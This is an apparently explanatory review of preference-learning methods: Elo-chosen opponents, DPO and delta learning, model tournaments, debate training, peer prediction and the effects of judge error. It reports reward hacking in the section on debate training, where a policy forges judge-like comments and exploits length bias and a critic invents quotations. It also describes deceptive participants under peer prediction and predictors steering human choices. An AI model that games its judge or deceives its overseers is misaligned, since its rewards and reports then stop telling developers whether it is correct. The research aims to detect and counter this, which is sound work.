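R is a rating, and the temperature T sets how strongly the program favors opponents rated close to the policy. The policy started at 1350 and its three opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With T at 200, the program would at first pick them for 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9% of prompts. A win against an opponent that the policy had a 10% chance of beating adds 29 points to its rating, and a loss subtracts 3. As the policy's rating rises, the program picks the stronger opponents more often.

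A judge model compared each of the policy's samples with a stored answer from the opponent, and GRPO turned the wins and losses into advantages. A sample that was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's answer automatically got zero. The team also trained policies against single fixed opponents and with pointwise scores from a reward model. These are the results after 500 steps on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with those of a reference model, and on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten:

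| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Pointwise scores | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |
| Against Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.6% | 35.7% | 7.76 |
| Against Qwen2.5 14B | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
| Against Qwen2.5 32B | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Against Qwen3 8B | 46.5% | 34.3% | 7.86 |
| Opponents chosen by rating | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

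Training against the weakest opponent improved the plain win rate least, as expected from the formula. But the policy trained against that opponent had the highest length-adjusted win rate in the table at steps 100 and 300.

Choosing opponents by rating tied with using the best fixed opponent on the plain win rate, which is useful because a developer wouldn't know in advance which fixed opponent would be best. The evidence that comparisons beat pointwise scores is weaker. The pointwise policy had a higher win rate than three of the four fixed-opponent policies, and it learned from a different reward model, which may account for part of any difference.

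The nearest opponent was not always the best choice. With T at 20, the program almost always picked the nearest one, and the policy reached its highest rating, 2400, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6% by step 900. With T at 2000, the choice was nearly random and the results were consistently worse than with T at 200. *Elo-Evolve* attributes the fall in win rate with T at 20 to Qwen3 8B, by then the only opponent, getting worse. That can't be right, because the team had stored the opponents' answers before training began. A more likely explanation is that the policy became too specialised in beating one opponent.

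Evidence from a card game also suggests that training works better against opponents at the learner's level. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents that trained against their current selves had test win rates 1.4 to 6.1 percentage points higher than agents that trained against earlier versions of themselves or a fixed strategy.

### Two weak models and a stronger learner

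A gap in ability between the models being compared has a different effect when the model being trained is not one of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on existing pairs of answers, regardless of which person or model wrote them, and needs no separate reward model.

DPO uses the formula for the optimum of InstructGPT's training in reverse. It takes the change in a policy's odds of writing one answer rather than another and works out the difference in reward that would have produced it at a given penalty strength, β. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

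loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log(π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x))

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one and π₀ is the policy before training. Each update moves the weights in the direction

β × σ(−m) × (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x))

At the start m is zero and σ(−m) is one half. As the policy comes to favour the preferred answer, m grows and the updates shrink.

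Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked whether a model can learn this way from answers that are no better than its own. In a small experiment, they used a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers, toward more headings, and went far beyond the number in either.

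The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. The usual data for its next stage came from strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge, at a cost of about $10,000 for the judging alone. Geng and colleagues instead took one answer to each prompt from a small model and one from an even smaller model of the same family, and always preferred the larger model's answer. These are the average scores on 11 benchmarks:

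| Preferred answers | Other answers | Score of the preferred model | Learner's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Usual Tülu 3 data | Usual Tülu 3 data | n/a | 63.0 |

The learner scored 57.2 before this training, so it improved even with teachers 11 points below it. But the teachers were not weaker in every subject. Qwen2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark and the learner only 31.2, so the learner's rise to 42.6 there may reflect a better teacher. GSM8K gives clearer evidence that a model can learn from a weaker one. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7, slightly below the learner's 76.0, and training on its pairs raised the learner to 81.5. More than a third of the total gain from the best pair came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model rates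 the answers.

Labelling by size was also fairly accurate. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and using its choices instead gave a slightly lower average, 62.9.

### Why a large gap can help

*Elo-Evolve* uses comparison results to distinguish the learner's better samples from its worse ones, which is impossible when every result is certain in advance. Delta learning uses the result only to label the better answer in each pair, so a wider gap between the teachers makes the labels more reliable. If the stronger teacher's answer is better with probability P, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of wrong ones by 2P − 1. This difference is zero for equal teachers, 76 percentage points at a gap of 2 and 96 at a gap of 4. The learner gets its information from the two texts, and the size of a DPO update depends on the learner's own probabilities, not on how unexpected the result was.

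This may also explain why larger gaps stop helping after a point. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Scores rose with the difference in average quality, as rated by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, until that difference reached about 0.55. They then levelled off, possibly because most labels were already right.

Two pairings made the learner worse. In one, the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred over the 32-billion model's, and in the other, over the 14-billion model's. Both answers in these pairs were probably much better than the learner's own. DPO can lower the probability of both answers as long as it lowers that of the rejected one more, and it did so here. Geng and colleagues suspect that the learner was unlearning good behaviour.

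They also proved that a gap between two weak teachers can be enough to improve a stronger student in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's labels moves it, on average, along c − r, where c and r are the stronger and weaker teachers' directions. Since c is closer to the correct direction than r is, part of this movement is always toward the correct direction, however poor both teachers are. The rest comes from the teachers' errors and does harm when it reinforces the student's own errors, but with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and hardly reinforce one another. For an 80% accurate student with teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs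 help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

In that example, however, the student can rise from 80% to only about 80.2% if the three models' errors are completely unrelated. Imitating the 70% teacher and stopping at the best moment would bring it to 81.8%, so the theorem doesn't explain why imitation hurt the language models. In another of the experiments, imitating answers from weaker models lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same data raised it to 64.5.

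### Larger models and reasoning tasks

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes delta learning at a larger scale. To train the version that reasons before answering, the developers collected pairs of answers to 200,000 prompts, with the preferred answers written by Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones by Qwen3 0.6B. Training Olmo further to imitate the larger model's reasoning made it worse, but training it to prefer the same answers over much poorer ones improved it. For a version that answers without long reasoning, the developers added pairs chosen by a judge model, and the two kinds of data together worked better than either alone.

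This supports the claim that a model can learn something from a contrast that it cannot learn from imitation. It less strongly supports the claim that weak models can improve a stronger one, because Qwen3 32B still performed somewhat better than the finished Olmo model.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the method also worked for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on mathematics problems. Pairs of unchecked answers from two small models worked about as well as pairs of checked answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Using a stronger model for the preferred answers barely changed mathematics scores but steadily improved results in science and coding.

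In another test, which complicates this explanation, they took right and wrong solutions from a single model and trained the learner on every combination. Accuracy in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the learner picks up other qualities of the reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. But some of the gain may come from DPO training itself, whichever answer is labelled as preferred. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing the preferred and rejected answers made the learner worse.

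### Learning a model's style by mistake

If the same model always writes the preferred answer, anything that identifies that model also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. If a feature appears in a share p_c of the preferred model's answers and p_r of the other's, then a program that looks only at that feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy

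½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the right label 75% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't lower this accuracy. Including answers from many models, each sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, does lower it, provided that bullet points are unrelated to quality.

Answers from models of unequal ability can differ in length and formatting. Qwen3 32B wrote Olmo's preferred answers. With the reasoning mode turned off for this measurement, it wrote the longer answer in 81% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. In a dataset of answers from many models, labeled by a judge, the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. For two other pairs of models, a simple classifier used formatting, such as bold text, to distinguish preferred from rejected GSM8K answers. It scored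 83% for one pair and 100% for the other, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

Data from a single pair of models also trained worse policies than data from many models. Judged data from many models raised the average benchmark score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Policies learned to tell preferred from rejected answers more accurately with the single-pair data but improved less on the benchmarks, which fits a policy that is learning style. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without a judge, three of four policies did better than with a single pair. One of the three, Gemma 2 2B, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8.

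They haven't shown that style caused the poor results, because they didn't remove the style differences and retrain. Their findings also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose best pair matched judged data on a larger OLMo 2 model (55.0 against 54.8). The two teams used different generators, so the method may work only with some pairs of models. The choice of pair matters because DPO can exaggerate small differences, as in the experiment with bold headings, where a difference of one heading led to 75 extra headings.

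Using more models does not always help. *More is Less* (2025) found reward hacking when safety training used pairs of answers from several models. Making the preferred and rejected answers similar in average length did not fix it.

### Pairs from the learner's own samples

Developers commonly avoid these cues by drawing both answers from one model, with the same instructions and settings, and letting a judge choose between them. *Icon²* (2025) warns that different instructions or sampling temperatures can leave recognisable traces even when one model writes both answers. The model that writes the answers can be the learner or another model. *DCRM* (2025) notes that developers can reuse pairs from another model to train many learners.

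Another advantage of the learner's own samples is that they contain the mistakes it makes. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), models assigned their own answers a higher probability than other models' answers in 84.3–96.5% of comparisons. If the learner would almost never write either answer in a pair, training on that pair may do little to correct what it does write.

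*CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs of answers from either itself or aya-3B, which has a third as many parameters. Training on its own answers improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings, while training on aya-3B's answers gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the answers matters more than their quality. However, this comparison changed both, because the answers from the other source also came from a smaller model.

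The learner's own samples must be fresh to keep this advantage, and a judge must evaluate each new batch, which takes a lot of resources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes fewer resources, in which developers generate one batch of the learner's samples before training and mix it with existing pairs from other models.

The model being trained can also supply just the preferred answers. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score rose by 0.4 points, from 63.9 to 64.3, compared with 6.2 points for the best pair in the Tülu experiment. The Llama model had already finished its post-training and probably had less to gain, so the difference doesn't show that other models' answers are better.

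### Models that compete and judge one another

Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, made each model in a pool a contestant, a judge and a student. The pool held ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data. One round of training goes like this:

1. For each of 1,000 prompts, the program picks a model at random. It then picks an opponent, either at random (60% of the time) or from the five models with the closest reputations.
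2. Both models answer, and the other eight score each answer out of ten.
3. The program averages the scores, weighted by the judges' reputations, and prefers the answer with the higher average.
4. The winner's reputation rises and the loser's falls.
5. After all 1,000 prompts, every model trains with DPO on all the pairs.

On average, a model wrote one of the two answers in only a fifth of the pairs it trained on. In the rest, other models wrote both answers, as in delta learning.

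After eight rounds, the best model in the pool beat the best starting model and four methods of self-training on 10 of 12 datasets. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from the best starting model's 77.8% to 81.3%, and a judge's average score for following instructions rose from 5.36 to 7.12 out of ten. Across three datasets, a pool of ten different models did 18.5% better on average than a pool of ten copies of the best one.

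The reputation system is harder to justify. A contestant's reputation changes by

κ × (own score − opponent's score) × tanh(s) × max(|Φ(z) − Φ(−z)|, ε)

Here κ is a constant, s is the recent variability of the contestant's reputation, z is its lead in reputation divided by the two models' combined variability, Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability and ε is a small minimum. The last factor does not depend on which contestant was the favourite, although Jiang and colleagues say that it gives larger rewards for beating stronger opponents. If z is 1 or −1, the factor is 0.68, so a favourite gains as much as an underdog that wins by the same score with the same variability. Between equals, the factor drops to its minimum. Reputations therefore change most in mismatches, even when the favourite wins, whereas Elo ratings hardly change after an expected win.

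A model's reputation also correlated only weakly with its performance (0.21 on average). Even so, when the researchers stopped updating reputations, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 76.5%, below that of the best starting model. On all four datasets they tested, removing the preference for close opponents hurt performance less than removing random opponents, so variety seems to have mattered more than even matches.

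In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed how models were paired over time. Early rounds favour opponents with very different reputations, to produce clear winners, and later rounds favour those with similar reputations, to teach finer distinctions. The method also learns to favour prompts that are hard but not impossible and that separate the two answers by a suitable margin.

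With GRPO, the new method beat Sparta's average by 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2% in three pools of models. With DPO, which Sparta also used, it beat Sparta by 4.6% and 1.3% in the first two pools and trailed by 0.5% in the third. Part of the improvement therefore came from switching from DPO to GRPO, and these figures don't separate the effect of the matchmaking from that of the prompts.

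## Copies rewarded against each other: debate and peer prediction

In most of the contests so far, the copies write their answers separately and a judge then compares them. In debate training, one copy attacks what another has written, to expose errors the judge might miss. Peer prediction scores each answer by how well it helps predict the other copies' answers, without a judge of quality. A third method trains two predictors whose scores always add up to zero. All three methods assume that the copies do not cooperate.

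### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained one policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both sides in debates about competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the setup resembled an older model supervising a newer one.

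A debate goes like this:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, the same policy with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both texts and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes go to Alice, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

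For each problem, the program randomly picks which role to train. If it picks Alice, the policy writes several solutions, and each gets its own critique. If it picks Bob, the policy writes one solution and several critiques of it, so differences in the critiques' rewards come only from their content and the judge's inconsistency. Both kinds of sample update the same weights.

After training, developers would use only Alice's solutions. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. Bob may even lie, as long as Alice's solutions get better.

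### Accuracy with and without the critic

The team also trained a policy on the judge's votes alone, without Bob. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems soon peaked and fell because the policy had learned to persuade the judge. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions contained passages written to look like comments by the judge or Bob. By 60% of the way through, nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

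These tricks carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A policy trained on the true answers earned much less reward on new problems than on its training problems. The gap was small for policies trained on the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

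With Bob in place, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is small, and the 77.3% figure comes from a single training run. The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

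Slower learning may be a simpler explanation for part of the stability. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train Alice, which would also delay any decline in accuracy. But accuracy stopped rising about 40% of the way through training and had not declined by the end.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The policy exploited this judge faster than one that read a single solution, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. The test was preliminary, but it is a reason for caution about tournaments on problems like these. A second solution gives the judge a comparison, but it doesn't point out the mistake in the first. In early tests, adding a critic that was not being trained worked no better than using the judge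 alone.

### Why Bob had to be brief

In the first debate experiments, Bob learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. Bob's critiques grew longer until Bob won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, but left Bob's private reasoning unlimited. All three limits kept training stable.

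Bob still tried to sway the judge. Some critiques pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number could be complex, or announced a catastrophic flaw in bold type and capitals. Bob's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training Bob often did. By the end, Bob rarely conceded that a solution was correct and behaved just like a version told to argue against every solution, because both earned reward only when Alice lost votes.

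A subtle error may take more than the 150-word limit to explain. The judge can also be hard to convince. When the team trained Bob separately with the true answers, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. The judge also has to rule on the final answer, which can be right even if Bob has found a real flaw in the reasoning. In that case the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than checking one disputed step.

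### The advantage of moving second

Bob writes after seeing Alice's solution and can aim at its weakest point, while Alice has to prepare for any attack. For example, take the three poems that beat one another in a circle, each by 70% to 30%. A player who has to reveal a poem first wins only 30% of the time, because the opponent can choose the poem that beats it. If both players choose at once, each can secure 50% by picking at random.

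Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, base their analysis of debate on a general form of this result:

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) ≤ min over y of (max over x of u(x, y))

x is one player's move, y is the opponent's, and u is the payoff to the player choosing x. The left side is the payoff that player can guarantee by moving first, and the right side is the payoff they can guarantee by moving second. In the poem game, the two sides are 30% and 70%.

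In their model, two debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge who will hear only a limited number. If there is time for every relevant fact, the speaking order makes no difference, because either debater can ensure that the judge learns the truth. With less time, the order can decide the outcome. Suppose the question is how likely a plan is to succeed, and the debater arguing for a high figure can bring the judge to 0.7 by speaking second but only to 0.3 by speaking first. Any answer between 0.3 and 0.7 is then equally good for a debater to give, whatever the truth is, so the winning answer could be off by 0.2 or more. A large effect of speaking order is therefore a sign that the debate isn't leading the judge to the truth.

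Kovařík and Carey make the contest fair by choosing the order at random, but this isn't possible for Alice and Bob because a critique has to follow the solution. A constant advantage for Bob still cancels out if training compares Alice's solutions only with one another. But if Bob wins nearly every time, the votes carry little information, as in other lopsided contests. The word limit prevents this by handicapping Bob, just as employers in Lazear and Rosen's model handicap a stronger worker.

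Kenton and colleagues also gave Alice a final rebuttal after Bob's critique, which made no difference with the standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. This weaker judge was most accurate after debates with a rebuttal, less accurate after debates without one, and least accurate alone. With the rebuttal, it was almost as accurate as the standard judge was in ordinary debates. The arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and Alice replied with capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

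Human judges can favor the debater who speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. A developer who replaced the judge model with people might therefore have to correct for an advantage to the first speaker rather than the second.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes use of the second mover's advantage. One policy, the Leader, writes an answer, and another, the Follower, reads it and tries to write one that readers prefer. Suppose 40% of readers rank three poems A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Poem A does worst against C, where 40% of readers prefer it, while B's worst result is 35% and C's is 25%. The Leader should therefore always write A, and the Follower should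 reply with C. Neither needs to pick at random, as a minimax policy would. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the Leader did about as well as a policy trained by Nash learning, and the Follower did better than both that policy and one trained on a reward model. The second mover's text is worth keeping here, unlike in debate, but users have to wait for two answers.

### Theory and training

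Proofs about debate usually assume that both sides play as well as possible, which training may not achieve. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a form of debate with strong theoretical guarantees. One model, the prover, splits a claim about a long text into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim on which the estimator seems most mistaken, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. In theory, honest provers do better than dishonest ones, but in the tests the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped producing anything informative.

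Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and gradient training, and argue that the models' size isn't the whole reason. Their experiments can't settle this, because both models had only 1 billion parameters and the prover received at most 20 updates. Training went better at DeepMind's scale. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training and found that both improved early and then levelled off, with no clear sign of the cycling that can occur in self-play.

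### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction began as a way to reward honest answers in surveys and crowdsourcing when nobody knows the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. One participant is the source, whose answer receives the score, and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it:

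score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, the score is −0.69. The expert never has to say which answer is right. Every participant takes a turn as the source for every target, and its final score is the average of its scores from those turns.

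Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely to be correct. Two models each get it right 80% of the time, independently of each other, so they agree 68% of the time. An expert who knows this and reads "yes" from the source gives a 68% chance that the target also says yes. The source's score is log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, if the two answers match and log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, if they don't. If the target is honest, the source's choices lead to these averages:

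| Source's answer | Matches the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What it believes | 68% | +0.07 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of what it believes | 32% | −0.21 |

Honest answers score higher than both lies and answers that carry no information. Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that generalizes this result. If all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, and the experts report their probabilities honestly, no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward.

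The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria with equally high rewards. If both models in the example always say the opposite of what they believe, they still match 68% of the time and their average reward is still 0.07. If training converged to this equilibrium, the policy would usually be wrong, and no one could detect this from the reward.

Shared beliefs are also a strong assumption, since developers train models on different data. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains close to an equilibrium without shared beliefs if there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs come from the same population. For a question with four possible answers, if the constants for the link between answers and for the disagreement between models are both 0.5, their formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that a lie gains no more than 0.1.

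### Training with a very small expert

The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The participants were copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert, SmolLM, had only 135 million parameters. For each question, DPO used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

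Qiu and colleagues first made a Llama model untruthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. DPO on 120,000 of the scored pairs then restored most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than DPO on pairs chosen by an ordinary judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not learned to deceive, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can repair a model but not that it can improve a sound one. Because the pairs were fixed before DPO began, the experiment also could not test whether a policy would find answers that exploit the scoring, as DeepMind's policy did with its judge.

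A second set of experiments measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants were copies of one model with different instructions, and the experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap between expert and participants grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

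Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a capable expert can work out most of the answer alone, so the source's answer hardly changes its estimate. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it a great deal and a deceptive one misleads it badly, which widens the gap between the two scores.

Their more detailed results are less consistent. Across 36 pairings of experts and participants, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. The best result came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and participants with 1.5 billion, the reverse of the predicted pattern. Weak experts also have no general advantage at recognizing correct answers. With peer prediction, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 for a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 for a 7-billion-parameter one, while an ordinary 7-billion-parameter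 judge reached 0.24. A developer who has a capable judge and no reason to fear deception would do better to use the judge.

Whether the method rewards honesty also depends on the size of the expert and how many participants are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

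How closely peer prediction scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method worked best in subjects where answers are often easy to check, even though it is meant for questions without an answer key.

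### Two predictors with opposing scores

A model that predicts the results of possible actions can improve its score by influencing which action people choose. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it gives the true probabilities, people choose the first action and the model's average score is −0.69. If it instead gives the first action only a 20% chance of success, people choose the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the model's average score rises to −0.56.

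Hudson solves this by asking two models and giving each its own score minus the other's. When they disagree about an action, people act on the more favourable prediction. If one model tells the same lie and the other is honest, people still choose the first action, and the liar averages −0.92 − (−0.69), or about −0.22. If both are honest, each averages zero whichever action people take, so neither gains by steering the choice. Hudson proves that among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and models alike, only those with opposing scores can remove the gain from steering.

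The proof assumes that both models know the true probabilities. If one model were consistently better at predicting some outcomes, it could gain by steering people towards them. One suggestion is to use two copies of the same model and make small random changes to their inputs. For example, two copies predicting whether someone will like a film might each see 1,000 of that person's ratings, with a different ten changed for each copy. Neither copy would then have a lasting advantage, although a small change to the inputs could sometimes change a prediction a lot.

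Hudson tested a similar idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, produced two different predictions from one model, and each update treated the other prediction as fixed. Models trained this way, or against an exact copy, did not learn to manipulate the choice of action, while models trained on accuracy alone did. When a model already manipulated the choice, dropout removed the manipulation faster and more fully than an exact copy did. Hudson suspects this was because disagreements between the two predictions led to a wider range of actions. The simulation made manipulation unusually easy to learn, because the gradient included each prediction's effect on the choice of action, an effect that ordinary training on past data leaves out.

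## What errors in the comparisons do to the learned signal

A judge that compares the same two goldfish poems twice may pick a different winner each time, which is a random flip. A judge may also favour whichever poem is longer, which is a bias. Two readers may disagree because one likes jokes and the other likes neat rhymes, and neither has made a mistake. Collecting more comparisons averages out random flips but doesn't remove a bias. It also measures the disagreement between readers without settling it.

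### Random flips shrink the signal

Suppose a careful judge would prefer poem A to poem B in a share p of comparisons. A careless judge reports the wrong winner in a share e of cases, whichever poem that is. The win rate that training sees is

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If the judge flips each verdict with probability e, the centred win rate, which acts as the advantage in self-play, is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The policy-gradient update is proportional to the advantage, so on average it still points in the right direction but shrinks by the same factor. For example, if the judge flips 20% of verdicts, the average update is 60% as long.

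The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. For a close pair, making up for the weaker signal therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many:

| Verdicts flipped | Signal left | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

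Flips increase the number of comparisons needed by a larger factor when the pair is lopsided, because they also make the verdicts more variable. If p is 90%, a flip rate of 20% multiplies the number needed by nearly six.

When more than 50% of the comparisons are wrong, the learned signal reverses and favors the worse output. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices contradicted the true reward in 55% and 60% of cases in two datasets for a simulated robot hand. If those errors were random, a policy that learned from the choices would get worse at the task. In the same paper's tests on a simulated four-legged robot, where some comparisons were artificially flipped, every preference-based method did worse as the flip rate approached 50%.

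Flipped comparisons also shrink the differences in a fitted reward. If 20% of comparisons are flipped, a true 90% preference appears as 74%, and the log-odds, which are the difference in Bradley-Terry strength, fall from 2.20 to 1.05. Large differences shrink the most because no answer can appear to win more than 80% of the time. The fitted difference between two answers compared directly therefore can't exceed 1.39, however much better one of them is. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by building an error rate into the formula, but the correction only works if the developer knows roughly how often the judge errs.

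The flips don't change the order of the answers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model needs only the order to pick the best of several answers. Their argument holds even if judges err more often on close pairs, as long as they are right at least half the time. But in training with a KL penalty, the size of the gap between rewards also matters. With a penalty strength of 1, the 90% preference should multiply the policy's odds of writing the better poem by 9, but after the flips it multiplies them by only 2.8.

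Real judges err more often on some pairs than on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated each comparison 50 times and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual one. The average was 2.9% on the 14 easiest questions and 23.6% on the other 15. By the formula above, the judge keeps about 94% of the signal on the easy questions and 53% on the hard ones. The test used pairs of similar quality, as samples from a single policy often are, so 23.6% may be closer to the rate in training.

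### Ranks keep their spread when the judge guesses

In a group of two, GRPO gives the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. If the judge picks the wrong winner 20% of the time, the better sample's advantage averages +0.6. If the judge is guessing, the average is zero, but each update is as large as before because the advantages are still +1 and −1. Over 100 independent updates of equal size, perfect verdicts would move the policy 100 steps in a useful direction, while guesses would typically move it about 10 steps in an arbitrary direction.

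The same happens in larger groups. ArenaRL gives first place among eight samples an advantage of +1.53 even if a coin toss decided every match. If a consistent judge compares all pairs in a group of eight, the raw win rates run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.33. If the judge guesses, they cluster around one half, and their standard deviation is typically 0.19. These smaller differences would produce smaller updates, but converting the win rates to ranks, or dividing by their standard deviation, restores the updates to full size.

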